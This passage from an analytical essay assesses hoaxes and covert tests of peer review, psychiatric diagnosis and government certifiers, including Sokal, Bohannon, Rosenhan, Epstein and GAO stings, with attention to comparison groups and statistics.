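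The invented data are a separate problem. Five of the twenty papers contained fabricated results, and journals accepted three of these, compared with four of the other fifteen. Reviewers normally trust an author's data, so if they accept an odd theory because it seems to explain surprising observations, it is difficult to blame the acceptance on politics. In a published response to Cole, the hoaxers compared themselves to investigators who test border controls with fake passports, but looking for fake passports is part of a border guard's job. They also said their data "weren't just fabricated; they were preposterous", but as Cole points out, 10,000 dogs in 1,000 hours is only ten dogs an hour, which is not obviously impossible.

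Lindsay argues more convincingly in the interview with Ngo that rigorous referees should have noticed the ridiculous arguments and methods even if they trusted the data. Some referees did notice problems. One questioned the rigour of the data in a paper about men who eat at Hooters, a restaurant chain known for its scantily dressed waitresses, but the journal published it anyway. Lagerspetz also found that the referees of the dog park paper asked for more details about its methods, which the authors then invented.

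In the same response, Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian (2021) defend their methods but agree with Cole that people should not think of the papers as hoaxes and that *Fat Studies* should reinstate its article. The papers still count as hoaxes in the sense used here, because the three always meant to reveal the deception. But the concession weakens their evidence, because the more closely the papers resemble ordinary work in the field, the less their acceptance can show about the referees. The case against the field then depends more on reading and criticising its ordinary work.

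### One flawed paper sent to 304 journals

The journalist John Bohannon avoided several of these problems when he tested open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors instead. He wrote one paper, in which a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells, and used a computer program to make hundreds of versions with different molecules, lichens and cells. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) quotes his aim of including errors that a competent referee should easily spot. In one experiment, for example, the drug was dissolved in alcohol but the untreated cells received no alcohol, so the alcohol alone might have killed the treated cells. Referees could see this flaw without doubting the author's honesty.

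Bohannon sent the paper, under invented African names, to 304 journals, all of which charged fees. When his article went to press in *Science*, 157 had accepted it, 98 had rejected it, 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be abandoned websites. Each journal received one submission of essentially the same paper, so the denominator is easier to choose than in the grievance studies project. Of the 255 journals that reached a decision, 157 accepted the paper, or 62%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 67%. Including every journal gives 52%, but that counts the apparently abandoned ones, which could not have assessed the paper. Bohannon told The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting* (2013) that two more acceptances arrived after the article was finished, which hardly changes the result.

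Bohannon took his journals from two lists. The Directory of Open Access Journals was supposed to include only journals with proper quality control, and the librarian Jeffrey Beall kept a list of publishers he suspected of taking fees without doing any real checking. Bohannon chose 167 from the directory, 121 from Beall's list and 16 that were on both. Among those that reached a decision, 45% of the directory's journals accepted the paper, compared with 82% of the publishers on Beall's list, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013).

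The breakdown is more useful than the total. Since the two groups received equivalent papers, the gap is good evidence that Beall's suspicions had some basis. The 62% total is a blend of 45% for the directory and 82% for Beall's list, so it isn't the acceptance rate for open-access journals in general. Bohannon could have moved it towards either figure by changing how many journals he took from each list. The 45% is the most damaging result, because the directory was meant to exclude journals that behave like this.

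The same article in The Scholarly Kitchen argues that Beall falsely accused nearly one in five publishers, since 18% of those on his list rejected the paper. That conclusion is too strong, because a careless publisher will sometimes reject a bad paper for a bad reason. The reviews suggest that this happened often. According to infoDOCKET's *Scholarly Publishing* (2013), only 36 of the 304 journals sent comments that identified the paper's serious scientific flaws, and 16 of these accepted it anyway. So at most 20 of the 98 rejections followed a review that identified the flaws. There is no sign that anyone noticed them in the other 78 or more.

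Bohannon would also have needed to send those journals a sound paper to find out whether they were filtering at all. A journal that rejects manuscripts for bad formatting or for falling outside its subject would have rejected a sound paper just as readily.

Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, which earn their money from readers and libraries. He told Retraction Watch that he had considered it, but that they usually take months to decide, and sometimes over a year, so he could not have tested a representative sample. He did not claim that either kind of journal was better. Many readers drew a conclusion anyway, although the journals that accepted the paper included some from Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer and Sage, publishers better known for their subscription journals. *The Science Peer Review Sting*, a comment on the test, argues that a fair comparison would need subscription journals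 of similar field, age and influence. It predicts that open-access journals would still do worse, because the best journals mostly relied on subscriptions, which might be true but cannot be tested with Bohannon's results.

### Healthy people in psychiatric hospitals

Rosenhan's *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (*Science*, 1973) tested a different kind of vetting institution. Psychiatrists decide who is mentally ill, and families, courts and employers rely on their decisions. Rosenhan, a psychology professor at Stanford University, wrote that he and seven other healthy people had gone to twelve hospitals in five American states and complained of hearing unclear voices that seemed to say "empty", "hollow" and "thud". They gave false names and, where necessary, false occupations, but told the truth about the rest of their lives. Once on the ward, they stopped faking symptoms and behaved as usual.

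According to the paper, every hospital admitted them. Eleven of the twelve diagnoses were schizophrenia. The stays lasted between 7 and 52 days and averaged 19. The staff never detected the deception, but during the first three stays, 35 of the 118 patients on the admission wards said they thought the newcomer was sane, often guessing that he was a journalist or a professor checking up on the hospital. Rosenhan concluded that psychiatrists could not tell the sane from the insane.

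Chance alone would not easily produce twelve admissions out of twelve if hospitals usually turned such people away, but it is far from clear that they should turn them away. Someone who asks for help at a psychiatric hospital because of voices might well be ill, and doctors have no blood test to check the story. The psychiatrist Seymour Kety argued that if he drank a quart of blood and then vomited it in an emergency room, the doctors would probably diagnose a bleeding ulcer, and nobody would conclude that medicine cannot diagnose ulcers.

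Robert Spitzer, who later led the revision of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, made the most detailed criticism in *On Pseudoscience in Science, Logic in Remission, and Psychiatric Diagnosis* (1975). He focused on the hospitals' decision to discharge the volunteers diagnosed with schizophrenia as "in remission", meaning that they no longer had symptoms. Spitzer found that psychiatrists hardly ever used this label for schizophrenic patients. He argued that the doctors must therefore have noticed that Rosenhan's volunteers were behaving normally.

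This answers the claim that the staff could see no difference between the volunteers and other patients. It doesn't answer the complaints that it took them 19 days on average, or that healthy people went home with a diagnosis of schizophrenia on their records. But Rosenhan's broad conclusion needed a comparison group, which he did not have. He could have checked whether real patients who reported similar voices to the same doctors stayed longer or left with a different diagnosis.

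Rosenhan also described a second study. Staff at a teaching hospital had heard about his results and doubted that they would make such mistakes. He told them that at least one impostor would try to gain admission in the next three months, but he sent nobody. At his request, staff rated how likely each new patient was to be an impostor. Of the 193 patients they rated, 41 (21%) were judged impostors with high confidence by at least one staff member. At least one psychiatrist suspected 23 patients, and both a psychiatrist and another staff member suspected 19.

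The design is clever because every suspicion had to be wrong, unless someone else was sending impostors. But it measured only false alarms. Suppose Rosenhan had also sent ten impostors. If the staff had suspected eight of them, against 21% of real patients, they would have been quite good at telling the difference. If they had suspected two, they would have been guessing. The first study counted impostors that staff missed when they had no reason to look for any, and the second counted real patients that staff suspected after a warning. Since the studies involved different hospitals under different conditions, we cannot combine their results to find out how well any one hospital could tell impostors from real patients.

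The second study does show that a warning can make checkers suspicious of innocent people. An institution that becomes stricter in response to a hoax may let in fewer fakes, but it will probably turn away more genuine cases. It is hard to tell from Rosenhan's figures how many more, because he didn't ask the staff to rate patients before he warned them.

### Relying on the word of a deceiver

Rosenhan's description of his own hospital stay does not match his medical record, which is a worse problem than his paper's design. He did not name the hospitals or the other volunteers, so for decades few people could check his account. The journalist Susannah Cahalan obtained the record for her book *The Great Pretender* (2019). According to the admission notes, he had told the doctor that he put copper pots over his ears to keep out the noises, and that he had thought of suicide. Most doctors would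 think a suicidal patient with months of hallucinations needed to be in hospital.

Cahalan found only one other volunteer whose experience appeared in the paper. She also found a man whom Rosenhan had dropped from the study, who had rather liked his hospital and thought it had helped him. Rosenhan wrote in the paper that he had excluded a volunteer for falsifying parts of his personal history, but Rosenhan had embellished his own symptoms too. After years of searching, Cahalan could not identify the other six volunteers, and she came to suspect that Rosenhan had made some of them up. She did not prove it, and he had died in 2012. But the reported twelve admissions in twelve attempts now rest largely on Rosenhan's word, and he misdescribed the one case that she could check against a hospital's records.

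The grievance studies acceptances are undisputed, since the journals' letters are public and four of the papers appeared online. The hoaxers' descriptions of the papers are in doubt. *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* (Cole, 2023) compared their public statements with the papers and found that the papers were often much milder. The hoaxers said one paper recommended making white students sit on the floor in chains, but it suggests *inviting* students to sit on the floor or wear light chains, and says they are free to refuse. They also said the dog park paper proposed training men like dogs, but the paper calls the training "purely metaphorical".

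The claim that attracted the most attention was that the accepted papers included "an adaptation of Adolf Hitler's 'Mein Kampf'", as the hoaxers put it in a statement reproduced in Freethought Blogs' *The Feminist Mein Kampf* (2018). Lindsay told the podcaster Joe Rogan that they had taken a chapter on what the Nazi party expected of its members and replaced "our movement" or "party" with "intersectional feminism". Cole found that this phrase appears only four times in the accepted paper, and none of the four corresponds to a passage in Hitler's chapter. One plagiarism checker put the similarity at 0.2% and another at zero. The two texts share some very general ideas, such as that a movement must not settle for half-measures.

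Boghossian also told Rogan that they had "more or less replaced Jews with White Men". That describes a different paper, which journals rejected. Cole found only one passage in it that clearly follows Hitler's wording.

Cole's method could miss a close paraphrase, since he searched mainly for matching phrases. But the historian Mikael Nilsson compared the texts side by side and reached a similar conclusion, in a *Haaretz* essay that Grunberg quotes at length in *Philosophy*. Only scattered words of Hitler's survive, and they come from one of the least ideological chapters, about how to organise a party, so a referee who approved the final text was not approving anything recognisably Nazi. Nilsson also notes that the hoaxers' own account says they "significantly changed" the wording and intent, but this did not make the headlines.

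Cole thinks the authors wrote their report in a hurry and misremembered their papers, though he admits that this is speculation, and he does not accuse them of lying. Journalists repeated the report's descriptions without comparing them with the papers, which were in a public folder. There are smaller discrepancies too. The authors said that 80% of their papers went to peer review, while Lagerspetz found evidence of it for 11 of 19. The 48 submissions emerged only after the first wave of news coverage, when the figure of seven papers out of twenty was already widely known.

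Most hoaxers probably describe their results honestly. But they have shown that they will deceive people for a cause, and they have an interest in the result, so their word should carry less weight than usual. They can solve this problem by keeping records that others can verify.

The dated list of targets that stops a hoaxer from hiding refusals should also include the first draft of every fake, a definition of success and an end date for the test. With those, nobody could have suspected the grievance studies hoaxers of choosing a convenient denominator, and readers could have seen what the referees changed. The hoaxer should then keep every later draft and every letter. Bohannon did roughly this when he put his correspondence with the journals online. Lindsay told Ngo that he and his colleagues had a documentary maker film the whole project so that they could not hide a failure. That was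 sensible, but a film-maker working with the hoaxers decides what the public sees.

Someone outside the project should also check the summary against the evidence before the announcement. An hour spent reading the papers would have been enough to correct the claims about chains and dog training. Where secrecy matters, as it did for Rosenhan's hospitals and volunteers, the outsider can keep the names confidential and confirm the details with each institution afterwards. If Rosenhan had left his list with *Science* or Stanford, Cahalan would not have had to spend years looking for six people who may never have existed.

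## Deception experiments with a comparison group

A few researchers have designed their deceptions as experiments, without the journals' agreement. They changed one thing, kept nearly everything else the same, and looked for a difference in how journals responded. William Epstein changed a paper's result, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci changed the authors' names, and Piotr Sorokowski and his colleagues compared different kinds of journal.

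Such experiments are older than Sokal's hoax. According to al-Gharbi, social scientists have been sending journals papers under false names since at least 1975 to study how editors use their discretion. Most of these researchers had a comparison group, tested a fairly large number of papers, withdrew any that journals accepted, and made modest claims about their findings.

### One study with two endings

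Epstein, a consultant in social policy, suspected that social work journals preferred studies in which social workers help people. He wrote two versions of an invented study of asthmatic children whom social workers had taken from their parents. The children's asthma improved in one version but not in the other. Serebnick (1991), in *Identifying Unethical Practices in Journal Publishing*, reports that Epstein sent the study to 146 journals in social work and related fields, half of which received the favourable version. Since the versions were otherwise identical, a referee who judged only the methods should have treated them alike.

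The favourable version was accepted 53% of the time and the other version 14%, according to the advocacy group NCCPR (2009), which campaigns against needlessly taking children from their families.

How much this gap proves depends on how many journals each percentage is based on. If the figures covered all 146 journals, with 73 in each group, chance would produce so wide a gap less than once in a million times, leaving little room for dispute. But *Time's arrow* (2014), an article in the Canadian student newspaper The Manitoban, reports that people did argue about Epstein's methods. The percentages probably describe a smaller group, perhaps the social work journals that reached a decision. For example, 8 acceptances out of 15 and 2 out of 14 would give 53% and 14%. With numbers that small, a gap this wide in either direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time, the conventional cutoff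 for statistical significance. Counting only gaps in the direction Epstein predicted, the figure is about 3%. Competent statisticians could reasonably disagree about such a result.

In a later experiment, reported in *Confirmational Response Bias and the Quality of the Editorial Process*, Epstein (2004) wrote favourable and unfavourable versions of two articles and sent them to random groups of 31 social work journals. The difference in acceptance was significant for only one of the articles, but the overall difference was significant when he pooled these results with those of the earlier experiment. Journals probably do prefer favourable results, but the size of the preference is uncertain and may vary from one article to another.

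Epstein also asked four judges to compare the referees' reports with a high-quality report from a prestigious clinical psychology journal. They found 73.5% of the reports inadequate. The judges did not rate ordinary reports from other fields, so this part of the study had no comparison group. Most reports in any field might look poor beside one chosen for its quality.

Epstein's main comparison supports the claim that a paper's result affected its chances of acceptance when its methods stayed the same. It doesn't show that the journals were easy to fool in general, and it leaves the editors' motive open. They may have wanted to believe in their profession, as Epstein thought, or simply found positive results more interesting. They may also have reasonably suspected that a study finding no effect was too small to detect one. Epstein could have separated the first two explanations by adding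 a third version in which social workers clearly made the children worse, a result that would be definite but unwelcome.

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) gave manuscripts to 75 referees for a psychology journal. The manuscripts described the same procedures but reported positive, negative, mixed or no results. The referees were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views, which fits Epstein's explanation. But the bias may be much weaker elsewhere. Discover describes an experiment by Elson and colleagues (2020), who gave conference reviewers different versions of a dummy abstract. The reviewers slightly preferred significant results, but the preference was probably too small to have much effect on which abstracts were accepted.

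### Published articles under new names

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, chose twelve articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, one from each of twelve well-regarded journals. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. These journals rejected 80% of submissions, and their referees could see who the authors were.

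Only three of the 38 editors and referees noticed that they were looking at a published article, so nine of the twelve articles went through review. The journals rejected eight of the nine. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, in many cases because of "serious methodological flaws".

This result doesn't prove prestige bias, though many readers would think it does. In a magazine summary in *Peer Review*, Ceci and Peters (1982) described the aim as looking for a "halo" effect, meaning that referees think better of a paper when they recognise its authors. But referees who ignored names and disagreed with one another could produce the same result. A journal that rejects 80% of submissions turns away many good papers, and luck probably helps decide which ones it keeps. Peters and Ceci picked papers that had already been accepted, so some had presumably been lucky and would tend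 to do worse on a second try under any name.

The table shows how likely the result is under different assumptions about referees. The acceptance rates are invented, except for 20%, which is the journals' ordinary rate.

| How the referees behave | Chance that a journal accepts a published article again | Chance that at least eight of nine fail |
|---|---|---|
| They are consistent and ignore names | 80% | about 1 in 50,000 |
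| They are partly consistent and ignore names | 40% | 7% |
| Their verdicts are a lottery, and they ignore names | 20% | 44% |
| They mark down authors they have never heard of | 5% | 93% |

The experiment makes it very hard to believe the first row, in which reviewing at these journals was both consistent and indifferent to names. That is an important finding, but the experiment does much less to separate the other rows. The result is only about twice as likely under the prestige assumption as under the lottery, so a reader who thought the two equally probable should now be about 68% confident in prestige bias. But the result is 13 times as likely under prestige bias as under partly consistent refereeing. The strength of the evidence for prestige bias therefore depends on how often these journals would have accepted the same articles again under their real authors' names, which nobody knows.

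Independent evidence suggests that referees disagree a lot, but not so much that peer review is a lottery. Mahoney found poor agreement among his 75 referees. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 experiments on peer review, Boudreau (2026) argues that disagreement is normal even without bias, because specialists notice different things in a paper and nobody can yet know how good new work will turn out to be. He concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable papers than at ranking the good ones. If so, a published article that is resubmitted should easily pass the filter but could still be rejected because other papers rank higher.

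There are other explanations too. An article may have seemed less new two years after it first appeared, even to a referee who did not recognise it. The referees who complained about methods may also have been right. Peters and Ceci could show that two sets of referees contradicted each other, but not which set had judged correctly.

To test for prestige bias directly, they could have sent new manuscripts to journals, putting a famous university on half of them at random and an unknown one on the rest. That would have taken many more papers. If the true acceptance rates were 20% and 5%, they would have needed about 75 papers in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference.

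### An unqualified editor applies to 360 journals

Epstein's study and Peters and Ceci's tested what changes a journal's decision on a paper. Sorokowski, Kulczycki and colleagues (2017), in *Predatory journals recruit fake editor*, tested which journals would appoint someone obviously unqualified. They invented Anna O. Szust, whose name plays on *oszust*, the Polish word for a fraud. She had fake degrees, fake book chapters from fake publishers, no journal articles and no experience as a referee. In 2015 they applied on her behalf to join the editorial boards of 360 journals.

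The journals came from three lists, with 120 from each. Bohannon had used two of these lists, Beall's list of suspect publishers and the Directory of Open Access Journals. The third was Journal Citation Reports, which covers journals with an official impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite them. Bohannon had left out subscription journals, and this list brought some established journals into the comparison. Two postgraduates who did not know the study's purpose picked English-language journals that matched Szust's supposed interests.

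The researchers then waited six months and did not follow up with anyone who had not replied. They counted a trial review or a request for an interview as a rejection, which favored the journals.

| List (120 journals each) | Appointed Szust | Replied without an offer | Did not reply | Appointments as a share of journals that responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beall's list | 40 | 15 | 65 | 73% |
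| Directory of Open Access Journals | 8 | 45 | 67 | 15% |
| Journal Citation Reports | 0 | 48 | 72 | 0% |

The difference between 40 and 8 would arise by chance less than once in a million attempts. When the researchers told the journals about the experiment, six denied having accepted her. The researchers reclassified one of the six as a rejection, which brought total acceptances down to 48, and marked the other five as disputed. Even if all five denials were true, the pattern would hardly change.

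The comparison is strong evidence that journals on Beall's list were far more likely to appoint an unqualified editor. The correspondence suggests that profit was one reason, since at least a dozen journals wanted money or encouraged some profitable arrangement, such as a conference whose speakers would pay to publish. One journal noticed that Szust hoped to gain a degree she already claimed to have, and appointed her anyway.

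Some journals with an impact factor may have examined her CV and found it inadequate, but one told her, "One does not become an editor by sending in the CV", and a journal with that policy would have turned down a distinguished professor as well. To find out whether these journals could tell good candidates from bad ones, the researchers would have needed to send some of them an equally unsolicited application from a qualified person. More than half of the journals in each group did not reply at all, which could mean that they judged her unsuitable, overlooked her email or were no longer active.

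The experiment also does not show how these journals treat manuscripts. A journal that is careless about whom it lists as an editor is probably careless about papers too, but Bohannon's test is better evidence of that. Nor can the experiment show that open access makes a journal careless. Epstein could decide which version of a paper a journal received, but nobody can assign journals to Beall's list at random, and the three groups surely differed in age, money and reputation.

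### Why Sokal was celebrated and Epstein was not

Epstein's experiment was much better evidence than Sokal's parody, but few people outside academia have heard of it. Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist of science and technology, compared the two in *The Sokal Affair in Context* (1997). He argued that people had badly misread Sokal's hoax because they ignored earlier episodes like Epstein's.

Epstein compared two versions of a paper across many journals to find out whether changing the result changes a paper's chances, and the answer could have been no. Sokal sent one paper to one journal, with no comparison, to see whether it would print flattering nonsense, but his admirers judged whole fields by the answer. The Manitoban reports that Hilgartner called this the "voila method", in which someone points to a single case and treats the conclusion as obvious.

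According to the newspaper, Hilgartner also considered Epstein's ethics stricter than Sokal's because Epstein never let the fakes reach print. That counts in Epstein's favour, but he also fabricated data and took up the time of editors at 146 journals. Sokal let his hoax be printed, but he invented no data and deceived one small group of editors.

The receptions differed even more. *The Sokal Affair*, an essay on a City University of New York website, lists the *New York Times*, *The Observer* and *Le Monde* among the newspapers that put Sokal on their front pages. Physics Today's *Commentators reexamine physicist Alan Sokal's purposeful 1996 parody paper* quotes the conservative columnist George Will calling the parody "a hilarious hoax". Epstein mostly faced complaints about his ethics, including a disciplinary case under his profession's code that ended in his favour.

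Hilgartner's explanation, as Lagerspetz summarises it, is that the Sokal affair reveals nothing about peer review but does reveal how much authority people grant a physics professor. *Social Text* deferred to that authority, and arguably so did the public when it accepted his uncontrolled experiment. The Manitoban, drawing on Hilgartner, adds that the hoax gave pundits a good talking point and that no ethics board could call Sokal to account. If this is right, many people believed Sokal's result partly because it came from a scientist and suited their opinion of the humanities, which is close to the bias Epstein had been trying to measure in editors.

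The explanation is plausible, but Hilgartner was defending his own field against people who used Sokal to attack it. He also compared only two cases, which differ in almost every respect, so he could not isolate authority as the cause. Sokal's hoax likewise could not isolate the cause of the editors' lapse.

Readability could partly explain why Sokal's hoax is better known than Epstein's experiment. Sokal's quantum gravity parody is funny, and readers can enjoy it without knowing what a comparison group is. He also let the journal print it, which gave reporters an embarrassing article to quote, whereas Epstein was more careful and withdrew his papers. But Bohannon's test made news with a table of acceptances and a dull paper about lichen, so a hoax can become famous without being funny. Readability also cannot explain the ethics complaints, because people usually ignore a dull study rather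 than accuse its author of misconduct.

The choice of target explains the complaints better. Epstein was a social worker testing social work journals, and his professional association had a code of ethics that forbade deception and required informed consent, so editors who felt cheated could complain to it. According to Serebnick, some observers said at the time that the charges owed more to "the outrage of editors he duped" than to ethics. After Mahoney tested referees in his own discipline, three editors tried unsuccessfully to have him fired or denied tenure. Sokal was a physicist, and the editors of a cultural studies journal had no such power over him.

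Lagerspetz thinks that the reception of a hoax also depends largely on the relative positions of the hoaxer and the victim, and Reilly similarly thinks it depends on how credible each is. The Szust experiment fits this view. Szust's team deceived far more journals than Epstein did, but those that came out badly mostly came from publishers with poor reputations, and *Nature* published the results. It isn't a clean test, because the researchers also had approval from an ethics board, informed the journals afterwards and named none of them. Those precautions may have prevented complaints that the journals' low standing would not have prevented.

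Sokal's hoax probably benefited from its timing, both because it appeared during the Science Wars, when an audience was already waiting, and because it was novel. Al-Gharbi thinks it became a major story because of that novelty and the journal's significance, but Sokal himself called *Social Text* marginal, and few of the people who laughed at the journal can have known it beforehand.

The order of events may be just as important. Sokal chose when to reveal his hoax and wrote the first account of it. The 2018 hoaxers also shaped the first reports of their project, and Reilly found that most of the coverage used material from their press kit. Epstein's professional association, however, was considering whether to discipline him in 1988, two years before he published his results, so many people heard about the accusation before the finding. By the time his figures appeared, people were already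 arguing about whether he should have collected them.

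## Covert tests carried out with permission

Epstein's critics could accuse him of misconduct partly because no journal had agreed to his experiment. Other researchers have run similar experiments with the editors' agreement. In the United States, government auditors also send false applications to certifiers on behalf of Congress. Permission removes some ethical objections and gives the tester access to records that a hoaxer never sees. But when the permission comes from inside the institution, the people who give it are usually not tested themselves.

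### Errors planted with the editors' agreement

The usual method is to write deliberate errors into a paper, send it to a journal's referees and count how many errors each one reports. This design, called a known-answer test, also suits tests of AI auditors. William Baxt and colleagues published an early example, *Who reviews the reviewers?*, in 1998. They invented a trial of a migraine treatment, wrote ten major and thirteen minor errors into the paper, and sent it to all 262 referees of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose editors took part in the study.

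Fiona Godlee and colleagues ran their experiment at the *BMJ*, a British medical weekly. According to the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), they took a paper that the journal had already accepted and, with its authors' permission, added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 referees in five random groups. Four groups knew they were in a study. The fifth received the paper in the journal's normal way and did not know it was part of a study.

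A larger experiment at the same journal was not covert, because the researchers told referees that the papers belonged to the study. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training makes referees better. Of 1,256 referees, 609 agreed to take part. Each was to review three published trials, to which the researchers had added nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

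In 2010, Emerson, Leopold and colleagues published the permitted experiment closest to Epstein's. They invented a trial of antibiotics for preventing infection after joint and spine surgery and wrote it up twice. One treatment did better in the first version, and neither did better in the second. The versions were otherwise identical and contained the same five errors. Each of 238 referees of two orthopaedic journals was sent one version at random. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that the referees knew a test paper might arrive within the year and could opt out, but nobody told them when it came.

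Schroter's referees were not deceived. Godlee's fifth group and Emerson's referees could learn of the deception only after they had submitted their reports, and the researchers did not mention debriefing in either published abstract.

| Experiment | Reports returned | Errors planted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | about 3 | about a third |
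| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 (median) | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, three papers | 418 to 522 each | 9 major | 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 | 29% to 33% |
| Emerson and colleagues, no difference between treatments | 210 for both versions | 5 | 0.85 | 17% |
| Emerson and colleagues, one treatment better | (as above) | 5 | 0.41 | 8% |

These counts probably make the referees look worse than they were. One referee, who had unknowingly reviewed a *BMJ* test paper with eight planted errors, described the experience in a letter to Times Higher Education. The referee had told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if they wanted. That review scores three out of eight on the researchers' scale, although it gave the editors everything they needed to reject the paper.

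Referees were better at rejecting the flawed papers than at finding their errors. Of the 199 referees who gave Baxt a recommendation, 15 wanted to accept the paper and 117 wanted to reject it. In Schroter's experiment, about three-quarters of the untrained referees recommended rejecting the second and third papers, each of which contained nine major errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) found that referees who did not recommend rejection had also noticed fewer errors. Training helped only slightly, and a later review by Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, reached much the same conclusion.

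Journals normally use more than one referee, which also helps them catch errors. If each referee independently finds 29% of the major errors, two will find about half between them and three about 64%. The real figures are likely to be lower, because referees tend to notice the same things. In all three of Schroter's papers, the error referees caught most often was biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments.

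In Emerson's experiment, 97% of the referees who read the version with a positive result recommended publication, compared with 80% of those who read the other version. Referees who read the positive version also gave the identical methods section a higher mark, 8.2 against 7.5. Epstein could not rule out that referees had reasonably distrusted a study that found no effect. That explanation is less convincing here, because Emerson's team chose a medical question on which either answer would matter to doctors, and a disappointing answer is a poor reason to mark down the same methods. But while the recommendation rates at one journal were 98% and 71%, those at the other were 97% and 90%, a gap that chance could explain. Emerson also measured what individual referees recommended, whereas Epstein measured what journals decided.

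Asking permission would make a test much less informative if referees behaved differently when they knew about it. Godlee's fourth and fifth groups differed only in whether they knew about the test, and they did about equally well. With roughly 44 reports in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, though probably not a large one.

The selection of referees is a bigger worry. More than half of those on Schroter's list did not take part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors than those who stayed (2.1 against 2.7). If the referees who never joined were also weaker, the *BMJ*'s ordinary referees would catch even fewer errors than the table suggests.

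### Auditors who deceive certifiers

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and its investigators sometimes pose as applicants. A committee or a senior member of Congress asks for each test, so the agency or company tested has no say.

One of its best-known targets was Energy Star, a government label for products that use less energy than their rivals. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became official partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 invented products. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the test ended.

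The most famous product approved was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system checked its energy figures, which were plausible, and officials conceded that probably nobody had read the description. As with Sokal's article, anyone who read the form could have recognised the hoax. Most of the other products were more like hoax papers with invented data, because their figures met the standard and only a phone call or a laboratory test could have revealed that a product such as the refrigerator did not exist.

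Under the programme's rules, only four of the 20 products needed an outside body to vouch for their claims. Officials checked with that body in two cases and rejected both products. They approved a third after the fake company confirmed by email that it met the safety standard, and did not decide on the fourth. Of the 16 products that needed no outside check, they approved 14 and rejected none. The numbers are small, but they show that the programme's protection came from officials checking with the outside body.

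The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy, which jointly ran the programme, agreed that it relied mainly on manufacturers' honesty. They replied that they also tested some products already on sale and that competitors reported cheats. The GAO had not tested those later controls, so its figure of 15 out of 20 measures only the first stage. In December 2009, three months before the GAO published its findings, the agencies were already planning to require independent tests for most products. The GAO's test was therefore not the only cause of the overhaul of standards, certification and enforcement that Wendt describes in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, although the embarrassment probably contributed.

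A year earlier the GAO had tested private ethics boards that review medical research for outside companies. In GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009), investigators made up a device to help women heal after surgery, its manufacturer, and a researcher with a forged medical licence. They sent the plan for a trial to three boards chosen for their light paperwork. One board approved it unanimously, and its minutes call the device "probably very safe". The other two asked so many technical questions that the investigators gave up. An employee of one later called the plan "junk", and a member of the other said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

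One approval in three attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, so the test cannot show how common careless boards are. It is much stronger evidence about the board that approved the plan. According to the minutes, its members skipped a further risk assessment because they believed a false statement that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the device. A search of the agency's public database would have shown that the statement was false.

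The investigators also created a fake ethics board, registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. The GAO turned down the request and destroyed the company's documents. The department also approved the fake device company's formal promise to follow the rules on human research, although the company had named the fake board as its overseer.

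Officials replied that three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 such promises every month and did not check the facts in them. The officials thought extra checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because a fraudster would probably be caught when applying for federal money. But staff at one of the boards that rejected the device said the department's approval number had made the fake company look credible.

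Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast IRB, the board that approved the device, announced in April 2009 that it would close. According to BioWorld, Coast had protested that its reviews had never led to serious physical harm to a patient and that the GAO had committed mail and wire fraud. Many more boards had to register with the government from July 2009, but the rule dates from January, before the GAO announced its results.

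In 2007, GAO tested the licensing of buyers of sealed radioactive material. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) explains that these buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or from a state that has taken over the commission's role. The investigators applied to the commission and to one such state in the name of a company that existed only on paper, according to World Nuclear News. The commission issued a licence within a month without checking whether the company was real, Fox News reported. The state's examiner wanted to visit the premises first, so the investigators withdrew that application. Two suppliers then offered to sell the company machines containing radioactive material, one of them with a bulk discount, according to The Washington Times (2007).

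The commission suspended licensing as soon as the GAO told it about the test, then tightened its procedures. ExchangeMonitor reports that the GAO later applied again using three more fake companies. Regulators refused two and licensed the third after an official accepted its assurances. Three applications are too few to measure an improvement, but hoaxers rarely go back to check whether anything has changed.

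The latest tests targeted the federal government's online marketplace, where people buy private health insurance and those who qualify receive subsidies for their premiums. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that investigators applied in October 2024 on behalf of four invented people, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued, and the marketplace approved subsidised cover for all four. For 2025 they applied for 20 people. The marketplace initially approved 19, according to The Washington Times, and 18 still had cover in September, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month.

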